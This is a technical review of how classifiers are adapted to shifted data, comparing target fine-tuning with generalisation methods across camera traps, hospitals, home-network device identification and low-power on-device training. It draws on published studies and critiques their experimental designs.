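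Prototypes on frozen features avoid this kind of forgetting. Adding the porcupine average leaves the zebra average unchanged, and the order in which classes arrive makes no difference. Classes can still overlap, as with the hyena in poor light. If the team later fine-tunes the feature layers, the old averages will no longer match the new features, and the team will need old photographs to recalculate them.

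### Frozen features or continued fine-tuning?

Freezing the features loses some accuracy on new classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured this loss by testing prototypical, matching and relation networks (which learn how to compare two pictures) before and after fine-tuning them on the few labelled target examples. They used eight datasets of photographs, handwriting, music notation and medical images.

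| Labelled examples per new class | Gain from fine-tuning, pre-trained on another kind of image | Gain from fine-tuning, pre-trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | −0.5 points |
| 5 | 9.1 points | |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Average | 7.7 points | 1.4 points |

Fine-tuning helped most when the type of image had changed as well as the classes. If only the classes change, as when porcupines appear at a familiar site, frozen features may be nearly as good as fine-tuned ones. Among the three designs, prototypical networks gained most from pre-training on other kinds of image. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also found that pre-training on the same kind of image, as standard few-shot tests do, raised accuracy by 9.7 points more than pre-training on another kind. Those tests therefore overstate the accuracy a team can expect if it doesn't have many images from its own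 domain. The difference was only two to three points on the two sets of ordinary photographs, and all the experiments used images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels.

Fine-tuning gained less when the features were stronger. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on CLIP's image network at 77.2% for a new classifier on frozen features, 81.0% for full fine-tuning and 82.3% for the best of seven more elaborate methods. The starting network mattered more, since fully fine-tuned networks ranged from 68.9% to 85.3% depending on their design and pre-training. Fine-tuning can also overfit. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) reports that a few-shot network called FRN became less accurate after fine-tuning on a few target examples, especially when the target images differed greatly from the source images.

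A trained classifier's advantage over prototypes grows with more labels. In the fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues, prototypes (class averages) and a trained linear classifier scored about the same with five images per class, at 60.8% and 60.6%. With 50 images per class, the linear classifier scored 72.7% and the prototypes 69.8%. Guo and colleagues suggest that one average cannot represent a class whose images form several clusters, as daytime and infrared photographs of porcupines might.

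Neither Galan-Cuenca and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested old and new classes together. If porcupines make up a tenth of the photographs, a loss of 0.9 points on the other species would cancel a gain of 7.7 points on porcupines. Unless the team can include examples of the old species in the new training, freezing the features and adding a porcupine prototype is the safer starting point.

Few-shot results also depend heavily on which images are labelled. With one labelled satellite image per class, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy could range from below 50% to above 80%. The best learning rate for the pre-trained layers varied 25-fold between ten such tasks. Because there were too few labels to test which setting was best, they fine-tuned a network with each of several settings and averaged the outputs, which requires running several networks. On satellite images, nine individual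 settings scored between 42% and 71%, and averaging their outputs gave about 70%.

### Removing classes

Removing a class can be as simple as ignoring its output. Suppose a network gives a blurred photograph of a cat a 45% probability of being a cheetah, 30% of being a leopard and 25% of being a serval. If no cheetahs live near the camera, the team can delete that option and rescale the other two, which makes leopard the most likely answer at 30/55, or about 55%. The team must know reliably which species are absent, but it needs no labelled photographs.

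Retraining for the shorter list can also make the network smaller. Profentzas (2022), in *Self-Reliance for the Internet of Things*, describes MiniLearn, which does this on a battery-powered device with 256 kilobytes of working memory. The device starts with a *quantised* network, whose weights are 8-bit whole numbers instead of the usual 32-bit values. MiniLearn then works in four steps:

1. It stores the compressed outputs of the first layer for new inputs, with labels from the user or another sensor.
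2. It converts the later layers to 32-bit numbers, removes some of the filters with the smallest weights if memory is short, and creates a last layer for the remaining classes.
3. It trains the filters on a tenth of the stored examples and converts them back to 8 bits.
4. It trains the new last layer on the other nine tenths.

Profentzas reduced CIFAR-10 from ten classes to three, a set of spoken keywords from 35 to five, and a set of physical activities from six to three. With 100 to 600 labelled examples, accuracy on the remaining classes rose by 3% to 9%. With 600 examples and no filters removed, it was about as high as after retraining on a server. Removing three quarters of the filters roughly halved the network's memory use and running time. Accuracy then stayed slightly above the original network's with 600 examples but fell below it with 100.

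Some of the gain may not have needed training. Profentzas compares MiniLearn with the original network tested on the remaining classes, but does not say whether that network could still predict the deleted classes. If it could, ignoring those outputs would have produced part of the gain without labels. The labelled examples also came from the same datasets as the original training data, so the experiments test a shorter list of classes but not fog or a new site.

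For the keywords, retraining on the device with 600 examples used 1,486 millijoules, while sending the data to a server and downloading a new network would have used about 210. However, retraining on the device keeps personal data there and can work without a connection. MiniLearn cannot add classes, and its new last layer has no output for removed classes, so a team should keep a copy of the original network in case a missing species returns.

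## What have comparisons across hospitals, networks and years found?

Researchers have often studied the data shifts that occur naturally between hospitals, between home networks and over time, but they have rarely tested target fine-tuning and a generalisation method on the same sites. The closest study to a direct comparison covers intensive-care patients and does not use neural networks.

Many of the hospital studies report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

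### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. The data came from four groups of English hospitals, or NHS trusts. The researchers moved each trust's network to the other three trusts in three ways:

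- They left the network unchanged.
- They reset its decision threshold on labelled local patients, aiming to detect 85% of infections.
- They fine-tuned all its weights on half of the local training data and reset the threshold as well.

The table averages the results of the three networks that came from elsewhere. Resetting the threshold does not change how a network ranks patients, so it leaves AUROC the same.

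| Trust | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally from scratch | Infections found, unchanged | Infections found, new threshold | Infections found, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

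Fine-tuning raised AUROC at every trust, but by no more than 0.02. The share of infections found rose more, and nearly all of that increase came from changing the threshold. Of every 100 infected patients at Portsmouth, the unchanged networks found about 67, the same networks with a new threshold found 79, and the fine-tuned networks found 80. A hospital that compared only the unchanged and fine-tuned networks would therefore mistake the effect of the threshold for an effect of retraining. Lowering a threshold also produces more false alarms.

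The local samples, half of each site's training data, came to about 11,400 patients at Portsmouth, 3,100 at Birmingham and 350 at Bedfordshire, and choosing the threshold required more labelled patients. Networks trained from scratch on all the local training data did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones everywhere except Bedfordshire, which had the least data. This is consistent with a network trained elsewhere helping most where local data are scarce, but Bedfordshire's test set contained only 29 infected patients, so its figures are very uncertain.

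Even the unchanged networks used some information from the target trust. Yang and colleagues rescaled each trust's measurements with that trust's own averages and spreads, much as test-time normalisation does. They did this because hospitals often cannot share the original scaling values.

The study tested no generalisation method. The closest equivalent was a network trained on pooled data from all four trusts, but even the unchanged networks had a higher average AUROC at three of the trusts. The researchers rescaled the pooled training data together but each test set separately, and this mismatch may have lowered the pooled network's scores. The network had also trained on patients from every trust, so its scores don't show how well pooled training works at a trust left out of training.

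### Generalisation methods at unseen hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested five generalisation methods (CORAL, V-REx, Fishr, MLDG and group DRO) on intensive-care records. The records came from four databases, two from the United States and one each from the Netherlands and Switzerland, with 311,400 stays after exclusions. Each network trained on three databases and predicted death, acute kidney injury or sepsis in the fourth.

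They also trained networks on the test database itself. For each outcome, the table gives the databases where these local networks had their lowest and highest AUROC.

| Outcome and test database | Plain training on the other three | Best of five generalisation methods | Trained on the test database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
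| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.826 |
| Kidney injury, AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Sepsis, eICU (US) | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.741 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

Local training beat generalisation in all six comparisons, even though choosing the best of five methods by their test results favours generalisation. But the local networks were trained on databases of roughly 13,000 to 124,000 stays, not on a small labelled sample.

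The largest gain from a generalisation method was on kidney injury in the Swiss data, where V-REx closed half the gap between plain and local training. On the other three databases, V-REx lowered AUROC for kidney injury by 0.05 to 0.15. Group DRO was the safest choice because it was significantly better than plain training in two of 12 tests and never significantly worse.

Training on data from more hospitals helped more reliably. A network trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when applied to another, while networks trained on several databases usually matched the best single-source network. This is useful because a team cannot tell in advance which single source will suit a new hospital.

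Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in chest X-rays in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They trained networks on two American collections and tested them on PadChest, a collection from outside the United States. For pneumonia, plain training had an AUROC of 0.718, the best generalisation method (CORAL) had 0.756, and training on PadChest itself had 0.841. Plain training's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs, so CORAL's lead may be due to chance. When the networks predicted eight diagnoses at once, no generalisation method beat plain training's 0.862, while training on PadChest reached 0.894.

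Local training does not always give the best results. Zhang and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care in the southern United States. Ordinary training on patients from other regions scored 0.879, while training on southern patients scored 0.852. The South barely differed from the other regions, so the larger dataset from those regions helped more than a local one.

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports much clearer gains from generalisation when predicting readmission at unfamiliar hospitals in eICU. The network without a generalisation method had an AUROC of 0.513, compared with 0.583 for IRM and 0.621 for UdonCare, the study's own method. But the first network was hardly better than guessing, so it was easy to beat. The study's "oracle", a term that normally means a model trained on target data,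 scored 0.693.

### How many local patients is a source dataset worth?

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, compared both approaches across different numbers of local patients. They used nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients in total. They tested linear models and sets of decision trees, so the exact numbers may not carry over to neural networks.

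Their generalisation method, anchor regression, comes from causal statistics. For environments e with n_e patients each, it minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,\frac{1}{n_e}\Big(\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)\Big)^2\right]$$

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary training. A larger γ adds a penalty for any hospital where the predictions are too high or too low on average. If predictions for 100 patients at one hospital are all 0.2 too low, the ordinary squared error is 4, and γ = 5 adds a penalty of 16. Like REx, the method assumes that a new hospital will show the same kinds of difference, only larger.

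Londschien and colleagues adapted a tree model to a new hospital by keeping each tree's splits and changing only the values at its leaves. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and one fitted to local patients. WiSE-FT similarly averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

Researchers drew local samples of 25 or more patients and found that the best method depended on the sample size. With very few local patients, the source model worked best without adaptation, and with more, refitting it worked best. With a great many, a model trained only on local patients worked best, and the source data no longer helped.

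For five of the six main databases, the source data were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For a Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting blood lactate or creatinine levels. A hospital with unusual patients should therefore start using its own data much sooner.

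The causal penalty lowered the squared error in creatinine predictions by about 1% at several hospitals and about 3% at the children's hospital. In the best cases, this reduction meant that a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the improved source model. These gains depend on a good choice of γ. Choosing it by leaving out one source hospital at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals.

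The experiment also combined the two approaches, since refitting could start from models trained with the penalty. Cross-validation on local patients selected γ from options that included plain training. The published comparisons therefore show that refitting helps, but not how much of the penalty's benefit remains after refitting.

### Changes over time

The conditions a classifier faces can change over time even within one hospital. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients at the same hospital from 2017 to 2019, using three-year periods as environments. The networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

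Generalisation methods, including IRM, CORAL and group DRO, gave results similar to plain training. Some did significantly better and others significantly worse, but the differences were always small. Giving some of the methods up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from the test years made no meaningful difference. On sepsis and long stays, networks trained only on labelled patients from 2017 to 2019 did better than those trained on older data, despite having fewer patients to learn from. The largest difference in AUROC between networks trained on old and new data was 0.071.

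*Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), covers a wider range of data: school portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. The benchmark trains models on earlier years and tests them on later ones. The invariance methods CORAL, IRM and group DRO treat overlapping windows of years as environments. A fourth, LISA, blends training examples that share a label.

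In the table, "fine-tuned by date" means that the model trained on the source years from earliest to latest, without labels from the test years. The last column gives results for plain training on data from all years, including the test period. Figures are accuracies, except for deaths, where they are AUROC times 100.

| Task | Plain training | Fine-tuned by date | Best of four invariance methods | Plain training, all years |
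|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school portraits | 79.5 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1 | 44.3 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 | 91.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 78.1 |
| Subject of research papers | 45.9 | 50.3 | 47.8 | 52.1 |

Fine-tuning by date did better than plain training on three tasks and worse on three, two of them by more than nine points. The invariance methods also had mixed results, and their gains on the portraits and deaths tasks were smaller than the standard deviation of plain training's scores. Using labelled data from the test period gave the best result on five of the six tasks, with a score 18 points above plain training's on the deaths task.

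In that last comparison, the merged training data may include some test examples, because Yao and colleagues describe the test set as every example from the later years. They also placed the boundary between training and test years where plain training lost the most, so the losses are larger than they would be with a typical boundary.

The second experiment, which is closer to real maintenance, updates a model at each date and tests it on the next few dates. The invariance methods generally did better than incremental training on portraits and hospital records, but not on satellite images, headlines or paper titles. They also had the advantage that they could use all the earlier data, which a device with little memory could not store.

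### Household devices on home networks

Internet providers and network operators want to know which cameras, speakers and smart plugs are on a network so that they can warn people about insecure ones. Classifiers can identify a device from patterns in its traffic, such as the size and timing of its messages. These patterns vary between homes and change when a manufacturer updates the device's software.

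Maali, Alrawi and McCann reproduced ten published methods, some of them neural networks, in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications* (2025). They recorded traffic from 90 devices at two test sites, one in Britain and one in the United States, with 13 devices common to both. Moving a classifier between the sites reduced its performance on identical devices by 7.5% to 74%. Performance also fell over time, by 19% after one week and by up to 86% after a year. The researchers conclude that such classifiers need continuous retraining, but they did not compare retraining with a generalisation method.

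They also looked into an earlier report that one type of classifier worked well on six datasets. The published code reused the training data as test data, whatever settings the user chose, so they left that work out.

In *Dynamic Inference from IoT Traffic Flows under Concept Drifts*, Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues studied traffic from 12 real homes in Japan, each with the same 24 types of device, for 47 days. They used the first 30 days for training and the rest for testing. They compared one model trained on pooled data from several homes with a collection of models each trained on one home. Pooling resembles plain training for generalisation, while the single-home models are specialised and might happen to suit a new home.

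When labels from an unseen home were used to choose the best available model for it, results improved in about a fifth of cases. Without labels, the program compared each model's confidence on the new traffic with its confidence on its own training data, and picked the model with the closest match. This reached 94% of the accuracy achieved by choosing with labels. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the new homes, so these results come from selection alone.

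### Delayed and costly labels

Fine-tuning on target data requires labels, which take time to collect. Bedfordshire's hospitals recorded 144 infected patients in the three months that Yang and colleagues studied, and collecting as many cases of a rarer condition would take longer. Labels can also be delayed, since a hospital has to wait 15 days to learn whether a patient has returned within that time. The best networks in the Boston study needed labelled patients from 2017 to 2019, so they could not have been trained by the start of 2017.

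For an internet provider, the main obstacles to collecting labelled data are scale and privacy. Pashamokhtari and colleagues suggest offering customers a discount for contributing data, or building a few test homes, but neither would provide labels from thousands of households.

Yang and colleagues propose that a site start with an unchanged network and tune it gradually as local cases accumulate, so it does not have to choose between the two approaches at the outset. The three ranges that Londschien and colleagues found support this order, since adapting to very few patients did not help. Routine care produces some labels anyway, such as the results of the hospitals' own virus tests in the COVID-19 study.

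Pre-training can reduce the number of labels needed. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) fine-tuned a network pre-trained on intensive-care records. With 1% of the labelled patients in the Swiss database, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the patient group. In every outside database except eICU, the pre-trained network fine-tuned on 30% of the labels beat networks trained from scratch on all of them.

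More source data can partly replace local labels, but it takes much more of it to get the same benefit. Londschien and colleagues cite work by Burger and others in which quadrupling the source data helped about as much as doubling the local data. By that estimate, a hospital with 1,000 labelled patients would gain about as much from labelling another 1,000 as from quadrupling its data from elsewhere.

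### Validating a different model at every site

If 20 hospitals each fine-tune a network, somebody has to check 20 networks and recheck them after every update. Rockenschaub and colleagues see the need for extensive retraining and retesting at every site as an obstacle to using such models widely, and hope better generalisation will reduce that need.

To measure a detection rate of about 85% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs around 200 patients who have the condition. If one patient in 20 has it, the hospital must label data from about 4,000 patients and keep it out of training. With Bedfordshire's 29 infected test patients, the margin is 13 points either way.

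Training a single shared model on several databases does not remove the need for local recalibration. The networks that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained this way often overestimated risks at a new database, even where they ranked patients well. A widely adopted model can also perform worse than expected. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, developed on data from 2013 to 2015, which raised many false alarms when researchers tested it at Michigan Medicine on data from 2018 and 2019.

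A shared model can keep its score at a new hospital and still do worse than a model trained there. A sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a network trained on MIMIC-IV scored above 0.81 on the same MIMIC-IV patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough data, even if the hospital intends to use the shared one.

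Local tuning adds a risk, because a network can learn a hospital's practices instead of signs of the disease. If doctors at one hospital order a fixed set of tests whenever they suspect an infection, the network may learn to predict infection from the order for those tests. It will score very well there until the hospital changes its procedure, so checking the network only once, at the start, is not enough.

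A hospital can reduce the burden by resetting only the threshold. Patients' scores and ranking then stay the same, so the hospital has to recheck only how many cases the model misses and how many false alarms it raises. At the four NHS trusts, resetting the threshold brought the share of infections found close to or above the level that fine-tuning reached.

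## Can a small device fine-tune itself in the field?

A hospital can fine-tune a network on a server, but a camera trap on a river bank may have only a battery and a small processor, with no internet connection. Researchers have trained networks on devices this limited. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends on how much energy and memory the training takes and where the labels come from.

### Why training costs more than prediction

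To classify a picture, a network computes each layer's outputs, called *activations*, from those of the layer before, and can then discard the earlier ones. Training adds a *backward pass*, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Take a layer with inputs a, weights W and added constants b, known as *biases*, so that its output is aW + b. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the backward pass computes

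$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\delta W^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=a^\top\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\delta$$

*TrainDeeploy* (2026) explains that training on a picture takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other helps update the current layer's weights. *Pagoda* (2025) found that memory traffic also triples.

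The gradient for a layer's weights W contains its input activations a, so the device has to keep those activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. Suppose a layer's two inputs are 2 and 3, and its error signal δ is 0.5. The gradients for the two weights are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the gradient for the bias is 0.5 whatever the inputs were.

*TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to save memory. It froze the existing weights, trained the biases, and added small trainable branches that work on shrunken activations. The table gives the memory needed to train on eight images at a time and the accuracy on three tasks.

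| What training changes | Memory | Aircraft models | Food | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 31 MB | 44.9% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| Last layer and normalisation layers | 192 MB | 68.1% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| TinyTL | 37 MB | 75.4% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| TinyTL, larger pictures | 65 MB | 82.3% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| All layers | 391 MB | 86.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |

Normalisation layers contain very few weights, yet tuning them takes half as much memory as tuning the whole network, because their gradients also need stored activations. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to whether training will fit on a device. Cai and colleagues calculated these memory figures rather than measuring them on a small device, and their tasks involved new classes rather than changed conditions such as fog or a new site.

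A program can also save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, but *MONET* (2026) notes that this adds computation. The program could instead store them outside the processor chip, but this uses extra energy. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements in which one access to off-chip memory used about as much energy as 200 multiply-and-add operations, while one access to on-chip memory used about as much as six.

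Training can draw only slightly more power than prediction. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) reports 0.50 to 0.59 watts for training computations and 0.40 to 0.50 watts for classifying 6.3 pictures a second. But a training run on 90 pictures lasted about nine minutes and used 0.07 watt-hours, enough energy to classify about 3,500 pictures.

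### Sending the work to a server

Millar and colleagues write that engineers typically fine-tune networks in the cloud because of these demands. The device then has to send its data and download new weights, which is impractical at remote sites and for devices with very little power. Tuning on the device saves energy only if the training uses less energy than this communication. In the keyword experiment by Profentzas, the training used about seven times as much.

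Sending the pictures to the cloud also lets people label them. A device working alone needs labels from a user, another sensor or some automatic procedure.

### Target block fine-tuning on a Raspberry Pi

Training takes fewer resources if the device tunes only the part of the network that suits the shift. Huang and colleagues call this *target block fine-tuning* in *Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices*. They divided a ResNet-26 into three blocks and a last layer, and tuned one part at a time. The choice of part follows the pattern Lee and colleagues found, with early layers for corrupted images and the last layer for changed labels.

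The table gives the accuracy of each choice and the energy it uses on a Raspberry Pi 4. Accuracies are averages over training sets of 10%, 20% and 30% of each dataset, all labelled. The flipped labels are the renumbered CIFAR-10 classes that Lee and colleagues also used.

| | First block | Second block | Third block | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures | 75.20% | 70.98% | 70.62% | 68.74% | 75.09% |
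| New subtypes in each class | 48.63% | 57.61% | 68.31% | 60.06% | 67.31% |
| Flipped labels | 21.25% | 38.69% | 64.27% | 84.74% | 61.11% |
| Average energy | 0.898 J | 0.708 J | 0.564 J | 0.325 J | 1.068 J |

When labels were flipped, tuning only the last layer was much more accurate than tuning the whole network and used about 70% less energy. When images were corrupted, the closest of the three cases to fog or blur, tuning only the first block was as accurate as tuning the whole network but used only about 16% less energy.

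The difference follows from the equations for the backward pass. If the forward pass, carrying the error back, and computing the weight gradients each take about a third of the work, tuning only the last layer avoids nearly all of the second and third steps. Tuning only the first block still requires carrying the error back through every later layer, so it saves only the work of computing those layers' weight gradients, which is less than a third of the total. Memory use was about the same whichever part Huang and colleagues tuned.

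The energy figures average two picture sizes. At the size used for the corruption test, 32 by 32 pixels, full tuning used 0.106 joules and first-block tuning used 0.090. The figures also exclude the 4 watts that the board draws when idle. They probably cover one update on one picture, since full tuning took only 0.53 seconds. If so, one pass of full tuning through 1,000 small pictures would take about nine minutes and use roughly 2,200 joules including idle power. First-block tuning would use roughly 1,900.

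Huang and colleagues measured most accuracies on a graphics processor, training on 128 pictures at a time. Training on one picture at a time, as the Raspberry Pi's memory required, lowered accuracy by one to two points in their check. Their method also requires knowing the kind of shift in advance. They report an average accuracy gain of 15.3 points, but this compares tuning the best block with the average over all four blocks. Compared with full tuning, tuning only the best block raised accuracy by 0.1 points on corrupted pictures, 1 point on new subtypes and almost 24 points on flipped labels.

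The result tables include neither an untuned network nor a generalisation method. The introduction's claim that fine-tuning can outperform generalisation is based on the last-layer studies by Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, not on the paper's Raspberry Pi experiments.

### WildFiT: making labelled pictures at the camera

WildFiT is the camera-trap system by Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues that pastes source animals onto current backgrounds. Before deployment, a program cuts the animals out of photographs and stores them on the device. At the site, WildFiT keeps each animal near its original position in the frame, groups several animals of a herding species together, and matches nocturnal animals with night-time scenes. Each composite image already has a label because the program chose the animal in it.

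WildFiT then decides when to retrain:

1. It compares each new background with a recent one from a similar time of day, and adds it to the stored set if the distribution of pixel values differs significantly.
2. After every 100 predictions, it tests whether the mix of predicted species has changed since the last update.
3. If either test finds a change, it checks the network's accuracy on freshly made pictures.
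4. It fine-tunes only if that accuracy has fallen.

To limit forgetting, WildFiT also uses older backgrounds and adds 20 pictures of every species to the number based on the recent mix. If that number is 30 for zebras and zero for hyenas, training uses 50 pictures of zebras and 20 of hyenas.

Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues replayed photographs from three camera-trap collections and compared WildFiT to fine-tuning on real animal pictures from each site. The table gives average accuracy.

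| Method | Serengeti S1 | Serengeti S4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on real pictures, labelled by the network itself | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Tuning on real pictures with correct labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| WildFiT, one update | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| WildFiT, repeated updates | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

WildFiT beat tuning on correctly labelled pictures by 18 to 26 points. The baseline trained on only as many real pictures as WildFiT had collected backgrounds, and some species rarely appeared in those pictures. WildFiT could paste any stored species onto any background, so its training data was far more varied. A stronger baseline would have combined the real labelled pictures with the synthetic ones.

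The comparison does not include a generalisation method. Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues argue that such methods usually need larger networks than a small device can run.

On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, one update on 32 pictures took 2.20 seconds for the whole network and 1.98 seconds for only the parts that WildFiT tunes (the last layer, the biases and the normalisation layers). The smaller update saved little time because the backward pass still had to run through the network. It also lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 86.9%. On a Raspberry Pi 5, one such update took 68 seconds.

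Replaying 37 days of pictures from one camera used 11.2 watt-hours on the Jetson. Seven rounds of fine-tuning used almost half of this, at about 2,800 joules each. The nearly 1,000 accuracy checks used about 15 joules each, which together equalled about five more rounds. Without the checks, many of the alarms that prompted them would have triggered a full round of fine-tuning.

Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues conclude that three AA batteries could run the system for 37 days. That is too optimistic for a complete camera. Their energy total averages only 13 milliwatts, so it cannot include a computer left on between pictures. A board that idled at 1 watt would use 888 watt-hours in that time. Fine-tuning also drew about 15 watts while it ran, more than three AA cells can normally supply.

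WildFiT starts with 80 background pictures. If the camera sent that many to a server for each update, these figures suggest that using the server would save energy as long as sending each picture and receiving its share of the download took less than about 35 joules.

### Labels from a drone's own movement

In *Training on the Fly*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi obtained a training signal from a second sensor. They worked with drones about 10 centimetres across that must stay in front of a walking person. The network estimates the person's position and direction from camera images. It outputs numbers rather than classes, so the accuracy results do not carry over directly to classifiers.

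A drone can estimate its own movement from other sensors. If it flies half a metre towards somebody who is standing still, and the network estimates the person's distance as 2 metres before the move and 1.8 metres after it, at least one estimate must be wrong. Training penalises such contradictions. Consistency alone is not enough, so the person also stands in a known position for 32 of the 512 pictures to provide labels.

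In tests on recorded flights, tuning the whole network with correct labels cut the average error, a score that combines metres and radians, from 0.61 to 0.27. Tuning the whole network with the drone's own signal cut it to 0.43, about half as much improvement. Tuning only the last layer with that signal cut it to 0.47.

The real flights took place in an unfamiliar room, with three flights per network:

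| Network | Share of path completed | Horizontal error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real pictures, untuned | 0% | 2.68 m |
| Trained in simulation, untuned | 91% | 1.05 m |
| Simulation, last layer tuned without full labels | 100% | 0.78 m |
| Simulation, all layers tuned without full labels | 92% | 1.03 m |
| Simulation, all layers tuned with correct labels | 100% | 0.70 m |

Most of the improvement in path completion came before any fine-tuning, when the training data changed from 2,600 real pictures of another place to 75,000 varied simulated ones. After fine-tuning with labels on the recorded flights, the network trained on simulated pictures also had a lower error, at 0.27 compared with 0.35 for the one trained on real pictures. Better initial training and fine-tuning therefore worked well together, although three flights are too few to rank the tuned networks reliably.

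Tuning the last layer takes little time and energy because the device can compute each picture's features once and reuse them. On the newer of two low-power chips, five passes through 512 pictures took 0.8 seconds and used 15 millijoules. These figures exclude computing the features, which the drone does anyway while it flies. The chip was not yet available for the drone, so Cereda and colleagues measured it separately from the flights.

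Gathering the pictures took far longer. At four pictures a second, 512 pictures take 128 seconds, or about 30% of the drone's seven-minute battery life.

### From benchmarks to working devices

Tests outside the laboratory, like these flights, are uncommon. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 70 studies of learning on microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers with far less memory than a Raspberry Pi. The studies that propose new methods mostly use standard image collections such as CIFAR-10, while those of practical uses mostly deal with spoken keywords, body signals, human movement and sensor faults.

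Few practical systems use methods that reduce the resources needed for the backward pass. Among studies that collect a batch of data and train once, Pavan and colleagues found no practical application that trains a whole network on the device. Most keep a pre-trained network frozen and train a small classifier on its features. They also found that researchers studying new methods assume a supply of labels that working devices rarely have. The practical systems that succeeded were designed for this shortage from the start, for example by having the user provide a few examples or by using a second sensor, as the drones did.

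Published energy and memory figures are also difficult to compare. Some studies report energy per picture, others per pass through the data or per complete training run. None of the studies of continuously changing conditions reports energy, although repeated updates make it especially important there. Many memory figures leave out the stored training examples. On the drone, 512 pictures take up 7.8 megabytes, nearly four times the memory needed to train the whole network on one picture.

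A device that learns also produces a network that nobody could test before deployment. WildFiT checks its updates on synthetic pictures with pasted-in animals. If these animals differ from real ones in some important way, the check can miss the same errors that the training failed to correct.

### When a fixed network is cheaper

One update may be enough if conditions settle down after deployment. If conditions never differ from those in the source data, Pavan and colleagues see no advantage in training on the device. Collecting extra labelled data and retraining elsewhere is more reliable in that case.

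Even when conditions do change, a larger network that never updates may use less energy than a small one that does. Suppose that both are accurate enough, and the larger one uses an extra e joules per picture. Over N pictures, it is cheaper if

$$N\,e<E_{\text{updates}}$$

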